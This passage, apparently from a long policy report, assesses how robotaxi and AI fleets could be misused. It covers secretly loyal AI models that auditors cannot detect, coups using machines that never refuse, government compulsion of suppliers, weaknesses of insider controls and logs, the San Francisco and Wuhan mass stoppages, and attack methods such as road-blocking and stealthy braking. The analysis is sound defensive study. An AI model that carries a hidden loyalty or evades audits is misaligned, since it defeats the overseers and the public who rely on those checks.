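Invented numbers can illustrate the first premise. If a coup needs 20 people and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If machines that never refuse replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81 per cent. People don't decide independently, since officers watch what other officers do, but replacing a person with such a machine still removes a possible obstacle.

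A secret loyalty can be much broader than the backdoors researchers have planted in robots, which mostly produce one kind of behaviour after one kind of trigger. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales from a later paper by Kwon and colleagues. The first runs from a loyalty that needs a specific trigger to one where the model is always looking for opportunities to act on it. The second runs from one fixed action to whatever the model judges most useful. A delivery robot that stops when it sees a certain badge would be at the narrow end of both scales. A military planning system that quietly favoured one general in thousands of different decisions would be at the broad end, and the coup argument mostly depends on a broad loyalty like this.

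Experiments so far support the narrow version. Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned openly available models to favour a chosen party under specific conditions. Auditors who had a realistic amount of information and could only question the models could not reliably tell them from normal ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which summarises the experiment, says it is not yet known whether current methods can produce the broad version.

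*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for testing auditing methods, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't reveal when asked. These behaviours include secret geopolitical loyalties. If an auditing method can't find the loyalty in these models, nobody should be reassured when it finds none in a real system.

AI systems can't yet replace an army or a civil service, but Davidson and colleagues' coup argument is about future systems, so this limitation affects when a coup might become possible more than whether the argument holds. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, thinks one of three abilities would be enough for catastrophic harm: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion or substantial control of physical machines. He expects automated research first and thinks physical control may take a long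 time. If he's right, secretly loyal robot fleets are not the most urgent form of the problem.

Training a model to favour one ruler could also go wrong by teaching it to favour authoritarian rulers in general, which would be easier to notice. Banerjee takes this problem seriously but cites two experiments in which secret loyalties worked as intended without causing odd behaviour elsewhere.

The more serious objection is that defenders have real advantages, and Banerjee gives five reasons to think secret loyalties are easier to defend against than *misalignment*, where a model develops harmful aims that nobody intended:

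- Defenders may be able to plant the same kind of loyalty in a test model and learn what traces it leaves.
- An attacker will probably use AI researchers to do the work and has to give them instructions, which the company can monitor.
- One attacker is unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so models from different companies can check one another.
- Catching an attacker once may stop that person for good.
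- The list of likely beneficiaries is short. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority people, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider, and auditors can test for loyalty to each of them.

These are good reasons to expect that companies could catch a rogue engineer, but they are much less reassuring about a chief executive. The people who read the monitoring logs probably work for the chief executive, who can also decide which audits take place. Nobody inside the company can easily fire a chief executive or lock one out. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and state actors, and he isn't confident that AI companies have the necessary monitoring in place.

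Checking one company's model with another's still helps, because the check doesn't depend on the first company's management. But Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable model to check its model with. A robotaxi fleet already has a similar problem, because every car runs the same company's model and a city can't easily use a rival's model to check it.

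Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, reach a similar middle position. They consider the danger real and neglected, but a secret loyalty's focus on specific beneficiaries gives defenders somewhere to start. They cite Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views, which shows that a widely used model can treat one person's opinions as special. But if xAI's explanation is right, nobody planted that behaviour deliberately, so it isn't an example of a secret loyalty.

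The coup argument is plausible, but its conclusion goes well beyond what the experiments have shown. Nobody has demonstrated a broad loyalty that survives years of retraining, or publicly identified one that was planted deliberately in a deployed model. For the next few years, an executive who wants to misuse a fleet would probably find it easier to give an order, as the Starlink case suggests. A secret loyalty is worth the trouble mainly for orders that employees would refuse or report.

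### Governments that compel a company

A government can order a company to use access that the government itself lacks. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get past the passcode protection on a dead gunman's iPhone. The phone would have accepted this software only with Apple's signature. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after somebody else unlocked the phone, so the courts never settled whether such an order was lawful. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Chinese companies have much less chance of resisting an order in court.

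Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested what a foreign supplier could do to its buses. It took two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL, into an isolated space inside a mountain. These buses have human drivers, but the Yutong has an update channel much like a robotaxi's.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The bus's cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send video out. VDL's bus had no wireless updates, so VDL had no such access, but it also couldn't repair the software remotely. Experts separately found flaws in a Chinese update platform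 whose customers include Yutong, and its provider has fixed them.

Yutong denied that it could control buses remotely. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it installs updates only with the operator's approval and that the updates affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions, not vehicle control. It also said that it stores data from buses in the EU in Frankfurt.

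Yutong described how it uses the connection, while Ruter tested what the connection can reach, so both accounts could be partly true. But a promise not to touch the power controls protects less than a connection that can't reach them. Where the data is stored doesn't affect whether the maker can stop a bus.

ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* notes that Yutong has this access legitimately, for maintenance, and Ruter didn't report that the company had ever misused it. Ruter also called the systems "barely integrated", according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), so nobody had hidden the connection as one would expect with a secret off switch. This counts against the idea that Yutong built the connection for sabotage, but it matters less if a government later orders the company to use an ordinary maintenance connection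 for something else.

Ruter kept its buses and began adding its own controls. The Yutong bus has only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter can disconnect it fairly easily. Ruter can also delay signals to the bus and examine updates before they arrive. It is developing firewalls, which block unwanted traffic, and will set stricter security requirements for future purchases. Its experts warned that securing buses will get harder as they gain more automated functions.

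The United States chose to exclude suppliers by country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars that communicate with outside networks, which took effect that March. It bans connectivity and self-driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction starting with model year 2027, and their connectivity hardware starting with model year 2030. Carmakers with such ties can't sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there.

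The rule exempts software written before 17 March 2026, provided no company with such ties maintains or changes it afterwards. The exemption makes sense because a supplier that can keep changing the software is more dangerous than one that wrote some of it years ago. The rule doesn't cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it wouldn't apply to a city bus like Ruter's. The department said it planned a separate rule for trucks and buses. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, using similar reasoning, stopped approving new foreign-made drone models, although it later exempted some.

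Critics of such rules are right that there is no public evidence of a Chinese vehicle maker stopping vehicles abroad on its government's orders. But this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a government could use a mass shutdown perhaps only once before foreign customers stopped buying, and would have good reason to save it for a war or a serious crisis. The same reasoning could justify banning almost any foreign product, so a government that uses it should at least show that the supplier has dangerous access, as Ruter did.

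The complaint that these rules protect domestic industry also has some merit. The United States had already put a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024. The drone restrictions covered foreign models from every country, including allies, and fear of orders from Beijing can't easily explain that. Waymo told Markey that it "strongly supports" the vehicle rule on security grounds, but the rule also keeps Chinese robotaxi companies out of Waymo's home market.

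A rule can protect both security and domestic companies, so the better test is whether a less restrictive measure would work. For Ruter's buses it probably would, because they need few updates and have one connection to guard. A robotaxi depends on its platform far more than a bus does, and a buyer can't read a large driving model to predict what it will do. The security case for excluding a supplier is therefore fairly strong for self-driving platforms and much weaker for simple parts that a buyer can inspect or disconnect. Excluding foreign suppliers also doesn't reduce the risk from domestic ones. The Austin dealer, xAI and SpaceX are all American, and a European city that buys an American robotaxi service has to consider what the US government might order its supplier to do.

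### Two-person approval, access limits and logs

Companies mainly use three controls against insiders. With *two-person approval*, one person proposes a sensitive action and a second must approve it from a separate account before the system carries it out. Access limits give each account only the tools its holder needs, and can also cap how many machines one person can affect in an hour. Logs record who did what, so somebody can investigate later.

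Two-person approval works well against one dishonest employee, provided the system enforces it and the second person reads the request. xAI's system evidently did not enforce its review process. Approvers also find it hard to keep reading each request when they see dozens of routine ones a day and almost never have a reason to refuse.

Suppose each of two employees has a 1-in-100 chance of being willing to sabotage the fleet in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance that both are willing in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The chance is higher if they are friends or the same criminal bribes both, just as two signing keys are more likely to both be compromised if they share a weakness.

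A shared boss removes most of the remaining protection. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance each year that the boss orders something harmful, and each employee obeys such orders nine times out of ten. The chance that it goes through is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or about 1 in 120. The two approvals have barely improved on the 1 in 100 that the company would face if the boss could act alone. It would take 22 approvers of this kind to cut the risk to a tenth, while one outsider who refused nine harmful orders out of ten would do it alone. (All these figures are invented.)

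Access limits have the same weakness. Two colluding employees can combine their access, and a senior manager can order somebody to raise the limits.

A company can make its log hard to alter by including in each entry the hash of the one before. Anyone who changes or deletes an old entry then has to recalculate every later hash. But whoever runs the log can do that in seconds, so an outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator, needs to keep a copy of the latest hash. Even then, the log can't show that somebody left out an entry in the first place, or that a recorded order was given in good faith. It also helps only after the event, and very little if the people who read it report to the person they would have to accuse.

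The remedy is to have people who don't answer to the same superior do some of the approving and checking. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that AI companies restrict access to training systems even for executives, and that governments get their testing tools from independent sources. Outside approvers need expertise and can delay an urgent repair. Emergency stops need separate rules, since someone could die during the wait for a second approval.

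The outside approver probably also has to be in another country to protect against a government, because a court or ministry can give the same order to a company and its local auditor. Ruter's plan to hold and inspect updates comes close to this arrangement. Yutong would still send the updates from China, but people in Norway would decide whether they reached the buses.

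## What happens when many vehicles stop at once?

Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in San Francisco in December 2025 and in the Chinese city of Wuhan in March 2026. Nobody has attributed either event to an attack, but both suggest what an attacker could achieve by halting a fleet. The cars stranded passengers and blocked traffic, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Blocking a particular street takes very few stopped cars, but a 2019 simulation suggests that cutting a whole city into disconnected pieces would take far more than any robotaxi company has in one city today.

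### Wuhan, March 2026

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March, people in Wuhan began telling the police that driverless taxis had stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reports that, according to police, a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 cars and no one was hurt.

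One passenger's screen showed a message that staff should arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that help was coming, and eventually got out alone. Other passengers could open their doors too, but some stayed inside because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

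Later accounts are less reassuring. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), a Korean trade-press article, mentions rear-end collisions and emergency call buttons that didn't work properly in some cars. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days after the event, also reports several rear-end collisions. These reports don't contradict the police, because a collision can damage cars without injuring anyone.

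According to the same commentary, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. That would explain why so many stopped together, but not why the other cars kept going, and it isn't an official finding. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while the Los Angeles Times says hundreds. Many of the others may have been parked, or the fault may have affected only some of the servers.

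Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. In early July, most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks, according to 凤凰网. A few weeks after the stoppage, China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Companies could not add cars, begin new tests or expand to more cities. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require a car to cope with an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance using only its onboard system.

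### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In doubtful cases, a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters analysis.

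Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and the assistants took longer to answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area that had lost power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in more than 96 per cent of cases the car then drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary traffic delays. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car. Some cars stopped more than once, and SFCTA confuses stops with cars when it says in its summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

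The delays grew quickly because Waymo's 70 or so assistants had to serve its whole fleet. If each could answer one request a minute and 80 requests arrived every minute (both figures are invented), the backlog would grow by ten a minute. After an hour, a car would join a queue of 600 and wait more than eight minutes, even though demand exceeded capacity by only 14 per cent. An attack on the assistants' tools would therefore do the most harm on a day when the cars were already sending many requests.

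Mobile networks also failed in places, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had trouble reaching an assistant at all. Waymo's explanation mentions only the number of requests. In San Francisco, and probably in Wuhan, the cars stopped because they needed something from the platform and could not get it in time.

### Emergency access

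The best evidence on emergency services comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well. It describes three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department:

- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other crews.
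- A stalled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5.14 p.m. Staff called Waymo at 5.28 and again at 5.55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At a fire in Chinatown, the first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car that completely blocked Grant Avenue held up another. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5.43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. Bilal Mahmood, who called a city hearing on the outage, contrasted these waits with the 30 seconds that a new state law allows, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

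The mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the car on Grant Avenue. She confirmed at 8.24 p.m. that all the locations he had listed were clear, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo's teams had cleared them before 7 p.m., but nobody had told him. A city can't rely on its mayor having a chief executive's phone number, and if somebody had attacked the platform, she might not have known where the cars were.

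The power cut would have slowed emergency services even without robotaxis. Calls to 911 were about 40 per cent above the daily average, and most were unrelated to Waymo. The city admits that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the power cut from those of the robotaxis. But it identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday, and it thinks staff were too busy to record many others. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The ambulance delay is the most serious documented effect, though the city didn't report the patient's outcome in its filing.

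### What changed afterwards

Waymo told the commission that it had added an alert for sudden jumps in questions about dark traffic lights. It can also now tell all its cars that a region has lost power, so they can cross dark junctions without asking an assistant (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is a good fix because it removes the need for help instead of just adding staff. It creates another command that reaches the whole fleet at once, but a false outage message would probably do little harm while the lights were working.

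Waymo was less forthcoming. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covers a January hearing at which the company withheld its stoppage figures. It released them three weeks later, but in March it still declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake after a failure in a blackout. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wanted federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety, according to Gioino.

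Traffic caused the next large failure. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars got stuck after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Lurie then asked California for statewide standards. He also cited reports that the manual override, which should let police and firefighters move a car themselves, had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

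California ordered Waymo off its freeways in November 2026 after problems in construction zones, not after a mass stoppage, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

### When do stopped cars block a road?

On the Wuhan ring road, traffic kept passing cars that had stopped in the middle lane. Stopped cars close a road completely only when they line up across all its lanes, too close together for other cars to weave between them. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates how likely this is if an attacker stops many cars at once in random places.

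Their formula is easier to follow in three steps:

*q* = (*s*/*L*) × (2 − *s*/*L*)

*N* = (*ρL*)ᵏ

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*ᵏ⁻¹)ᴺ

The symbols mean:

- *k* is the number of lanes.
- *L* is the length of the road.
- *ρ* is the number of stopped cars per kilometre of lane, so *ρL* is the number in each lane.
- *s* is the blocking distance. If two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are less than *s* apart, measured along the road from centre to centre, a third car can't get between them. The researchers use 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic.
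- *q* is the chance that two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are that close.
- *N* is the number of ways to pick one stopped car from each lane.
- *P* is the chance that stopped cars block the whole road.

In the first step, if two cars' positions are random points between 0 and *L*, the chance that they are more than *s* apart is (1 − *s*/*L*)², so *q* = 1 − (1 − *s*/*L*)². In the last step, *q*ᵏ⁻¹ is the chance that one set of cars forms a barrier, since a road with *k* lanes has *k* − 1 pairs of neighbouring lanes. The formula then treats every set as a separate chance to block the road.

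For a two-lane road one kilometre long, *s*/*L* is 0.014, so *q* = 0.014 × 1.986 = 0.0278. One stopped car in each lane forms one pair, and *P* is about 3 per cent. Six in each lane form 36 pairs, and *P* = 1 − 0.9722³⁶, or 64 per cent. Thirteen in each lane form 169 pairs, and *P* is 99 per cent. The risk rises steeply because six times as many cars form 36 times as many pairs.

The table adds a wider road and a short city block, using the same formula.

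| Stopped cars per km of lane | Two lanes, 1 km | Three lanes, 1 km | Two lanes, 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% | 10% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% | 40% |

Vivek and colleagues checked the formula against simulated traffic in which each driver kept a safe distance and changed lanes to get past obstacles. On a three-lane road, across a wide range of traffic levels and shares of stopped cars, traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the runs and kept moving slowly in the rest. As the formula predicts, how often the road closed depended on the number of stopped cars, not on the amount of other traffic.

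They also took recorded positions of real cars in US traffic and marked some at random as stopped. The formula again predicted the share of blocked roads very closely. This supports the geometry, but it doesn't show how drivers or police would react to a real attack.

### From blocked roads to a divided city

The team then used the formula to calculate each street's chance of closing on a map of Manhattan. They closed streets on the map at random according to those chances and measured the largest group of junctions that drivers could still travel between. If this group is hardly bigger than the second largest, the city has broken into separate pieces.

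Manhattan reached that point at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. With fewer than about 10, only small areas were cut off, and drivers could still reach nearly every hospital and fire station from anywhere. Above about 20, almost all the streets closed. Above about 30, only junctions with a hospital or fire station right there still had access to one.

At rush hour, a large carmaker could have enough cars on the road to reach the threshold. If each car takes up 7 metres, a full kilometre of lane holds about 143 cars. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State, so each would have about 14 cars in that kilometre, just over the threshold. The study puts the probability that the city would fragment at more than 40 per cent if all of one such company's cars stopped at rush hour, and at more than 95 per cent if two companies'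 cars did.

If the city's connected cars were instead split evenly among 20 separate networks, an attack on one network would stop about seven cars per kilometre of lane, and the chance of fragmentation would be under 10 per cent. This is a strong argument for separate networks, because the risk falls much faster than the number of cars an attacker can reach.

The carmaker figure is probably too high for 2019 traffic. It counts every registered car, including older ones with no internet connection, and assumes an attacker could stop all of them. The figure becomes more realistic as newer cars replace the older ones.

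### How close is a robotaxi fleet to the threshold?

The 829 Waymo cars in San Francisco's blackout area would reach 13 per kilometre of lane only if they were all on about 64 kilometres of lane (829 ÷ 13).

San Francisco has roughly 3,000 kilometres of traffic lane, so the third of the city without power probably had about 1,000. If all 829 cars had stopped there at once, there would have been about 0.8 cars per kilometre of lane, or about a sixteenth of the Manhattan threshold. The threshold could be somewhat different in San Francisco because its street plan is different. The lane figures are rough estimates, but the density would still be far below the threshold if they were wrong by half.

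Even Waymo's whole US fleet of about 4,500 cars, spread evenly over San Francisco, would come to only 1.5 cars per kilometre. Reaching 13 would take about 39,000 cars. An attack on a robotaxi company is therefore much less likely to stop traffic across a whole city than an attack on a large carmaker. This could change if robotaxis replaced a large share of private cars, especially if one company ran most of them.

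### Blocking chosen places

A small fleet can still block particular places because an attacker may be able to choose where cars stop. On the two-lane road in the example, about ten cars stopped at random would give an even chance of a blockage, but two stopped side by side would be enough to block it. Four cars stopped side by side would close a four-lane bridge, and 829 would be enough for about 200 such barriers.

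An attacker needs some control over cars' destinations or movement to choose exactly where they stop, but one who can only stop them could wait until many gather in one place. Robotaxis often gather without any attack. During the blackout, six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of an investigation by the US magazine Fast Company. After the July fireworks, dozens were stuck in the same area.

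The Manhattan simulation also produced serious local effects well below the threshold. When 2,500 stopped cars were spread across the island, more than 95 per cent of street segments stayed open on average, but in one run over 70 per cent of the roads just south of Central Park closed. The researchers picked that run as an example, so it doesn't show what would usually happen. An attacker would not need to divide a city to delay help to one building, and one car was enough on a narrow street like Grant Avenue.

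### How realistic are the assumptions?

The weakest assumption is that the vehicles are randomly positioned. Robotaxis gather at depots, events and busy pick-up points, so local blockages are more likely than the formula implies. This clustering also leaves fewer cars elsewhere in the city, so the same fleet is probably less likely to cause city-wide fragmentation.

The formula also leaves out junctions, because the researchers calculated that randomly stopped cars would block only about one junction in all of Manhattan that the formula missed. But Waymo's cars often stopped at junctions because they needed help with dark traffic lights, and a car in the middle of a junction can obstruct several streets at once. On the other hand, the formula counts every single-lane street as closed as soon as any car in the city stops, even if most of those streets have no stopped cars. The first error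 understates the blockage and the second overstates it, and nobody has measured which is larger.

The model also assumes that stopped cars are never towed and never start again, which is reasonable for the first few minutes but less so with every hour. Cummings estimates that a typical Waymo delay in San Francisco takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo. If each of the 1,593 stops had lasted that long, an average of 1,593 × 20 ÷ 660 ≈ 48 cars would have been stopped at any moment between noon and 11 p.m. That average is far below 829, though the number was presumably higher in the early evening.

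An attack on the platform could make recovery much slower than it was in San Francisco, where the cars still worked and most needed only an answer from an assistant. If an attacker had disabled the cars' software or the assistants' tools, crews might have had to collect the cars one by one. If 20 crews each cleared two cars an hour (invented figures), 829 cars would take about 21 hours. The crews would also have to drive through the traffic jams the cars had caused.

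Assuming no warning is reasonable for an attack, but it makes accidents look worse than they usually are. Waymo had about five hours between the first dark traffic lights and the surge in requests, but used them poorly. It did better in November 2026, when it tracked a storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that the flooding disabled. An attacker could strike at rush hour, when the most cars are on the road and a company has had no reason to bring any back.

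Stopped cars can also cause serious delays without closing a road, because traffic builds up behind them. In another simulation, on a grid of streets like Manhattan's, Vivek and colleagues found that traffic slowed at densities well below the threshold and came to a standstill at about the threshold itself, where the map broke apart.

No simulation published between 2024 and 2026 seems to repeat the Manhattan calculation with a real robotaxi fleet's routes and stopping behaviour, so the threshold of 13 still depends on one study. Waymo's records of the location and duration of each of its 1,593 stops would allow a much better test. San Francisco has asked the state commission to reject companies' claims that such records are confidential.

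## What could an attacker do by steering machines instead of stopping them?

Steering machines gives an attacker more ways to do harm than stopping them, but it is usually much harder. To make a robotaxi dangerous, the attacker has to change its software or misuse a command that affects its movement, and defeat or avoid the systems that keep it from hitting things.

### False destinations, false advice and altered software

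A false destination is the easiest false command to send, because the car normally accepts destinations from the platform. The car still obeys traffic lights and brakes for pedestrians on the way, so the harm comes from where it ends up. In 2022, attackers jammed part of Moscow by placing false orders that directed cars there.

An attack could be more serious with a passenger on board, because Tesla's remote staff can change a car's destination and lock its doors. Tesla wrote in its reply, in the set of letters that opens with Interiano, that staff can't connect to cars at will because internal software assigns them to cars that need help. This limits what a dishonest employee could do, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who controlled the software.

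A remote assistant's mistake shows what false advice could do. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash.

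All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks this case casts doubt on that, and it is partly right. Waymo points out that its cars can reject advice, but a car that asks for help because a scene is ambiguous has much less information to check the answer against. The case doesn't show that the car would have hit a child who stepped into the road, because its collision avoidance was presumably still working. An attacker could therefore use false advice to make cars break traffic rules fairly easily, but would find it much harder to make them run people over.

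Altered driving software could remove that last protection. In another case described by the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child, who had minor injuries. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so at 40 mph the car would have had about 5.5 times as much. An attacker who controlled the software could raise the speed and prevent the braking.

To do this, the attacker would have to get the false software signed and disable any separate emergency-braking system. Waymo's letter describes redundant computers, sensors and software, but a backup gives little protection if it accepts updates from the same compromised source.

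### Could a fleet-wide hack kill thousands?

Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by a US campaign group, claims that a rush-hour hack of internet-connected cars with human drivers could kill about 3,000 people. The group wanted every car to have a 50-cent switch that disconnects it from the internet. More than 20 car-industry insiders contributed, according to Automotive Fleet's *Connected Cars Vulnerable to Mass Cyber Attacks* (2019), but they were anonymous, so outsiders can't check their expertise.

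In the scenario, an attacker spends weeks or months planting malware set to disable brakes and airbags at 4 p.m. Pacific time on a weekday. The table applies the report's percentages to 3 million cars, the report's figure for a top carmaker's annual U.S. sales.

| Step | Figure used | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with the weakness | One carmaker's yearly sales | 3,000,000 | Rounded sales figure |
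| Infected cars | 80% | 2,400,000 | Assumption |
| Infected cars on the road | 7% | 168,000 | Traffic estimate |
| Cars that crash | 80% | 134,400 | Assumption |
| Deaths | 1 per 200 crashes | 672 | US crash statistics |

These figures give about 670 deaths, or roughly one for every 4,500 vulnerable cars. The report raises the rate to one death per 1,000 cars, which gives the 3,000. It argues that crashes would be deadlier without airbags, that the attacker would try to cause as much damage as possible, and that the attack could overwhelm emergency services. These are sensible reasons to expect a higher rate, but the report doesn't calculate how much higher. One death per 1,000 cars implies one per 45 crashes, more than four times the ordinary rate.

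Three million is a possible but high estimate of the number of cars an attack could reach. Based on the report's market shares, only General Motors sold close to that many cars a year. The 2015 Jeep recall covered less than half as many. But according to the report, several model years could share a weakness, which would raise the number.

**Simultaneous control.** An attacker could plausibly use a timer to strike many cars at once, without having to contact each one at the chosen moment. Keeping the software hidden in 2.4 million cars for weeks would be harder, since one mechanic or researcher could expose it. The chosen time is also odd, because 4 p.m. Pacific time is 7 p.m. in New York, when the evening rush is mostly over.

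The rate of one death per 200 crashes averages crashes at all speeds. Rush-hour traffic is often slow, so many of the 134,400 crashes might be minor. Brake failure on a fast, open road could be much deadlier than average.

The assumption that 80 per cent of the infected cars would crash is the weakest, because the report gives no evidence for it. A driver whose brakes fail can often still steer, and may be able to slow down with the engine or the parking brake. If only 20 per cent of the cars crashed, the estimated deaths would fall from 672 to 168.

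The report's figures therefore support an estimate in the hundreds better than one in the thousands, and even the lower estimate assumes an attack on a scale that nobody has demonstrated.

Removing the driver makes each compromised car more dangerous. An attacker who controlled a robotaxi platform could reach every car, not just 80 per cent, and nobody inside could take the wheel. Robotaxis also spend much more of the day on the road than private cars. Senator Markey's office argues that a car without a safety driver needs far stricter safeguards on remote assistance, and software updates surely need them too.

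In the worst case, every robotaxi would be on the road and every one would crash, causing about 22 times as many deaths per vulnerable car as in Consumer Watchdog's scenario. Most of the increase comes from having all the cars on the road instead of 7 per cent. In Consumer Watchdog's formula, having no driver only raises the share that crash from 80 to 100 per cent. But if drivers could actually keep that share down to 20 per cent, having none would multiply the deaths by five.

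Today's robotaxi fleets are much smaller than a large carmaker's. If all 4,488 Waymo cars crashed at once, about 22 people would die at the ordinary death rate and about 100 at the report's higher rate. Even at the higher rate, 3,000 deaths would require about 134,000 cars on the road, or 30 times Waymo's fleet.

However, even a small fleet could kill many people if an attacker can choose targets, so averages from ordinary crashes are a poor guide. In Nice in 2016, one man killed 86 people by driving a lorry into a crowd. To do this with a robotaxi, an attacker would have to direct the car accurately, which takes much more control than disabling its brakes. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that kind of control on a working robotaxi.

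### Slowing traffic without being caught

An attacker can also use moving cars to cause delays. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy* (Gunter, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies an attack on adaptive cruise control (ACC), a feature common in ordinary cars that keeps a set speed and slows the car to hold a safe distance from the one ahead.

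One possible attack uses altered software to make a car brake at random moments and then drive normally again. In dense traffic, the drivers behind have to brake too, and the slowdown can spread backwards along the road as a wave. If the cruise control needs to brake harder than the attack would, the software does not interfere, because a collision could reveal the attack.

The team simulated one direction of a nearly 3-kilometre stretch of a real US interstate, with four to five lanes and several ramps. ACC cars made up 20 per cent of the traffic. The attacker controlled between 5 and 20 per cent of those, or 1 to 4 per cent of all vehicles. Each simulated attack lasted 100 minutes, and the team tried three braking strengths. The last column of the table is the braking rate multiplied by the time.

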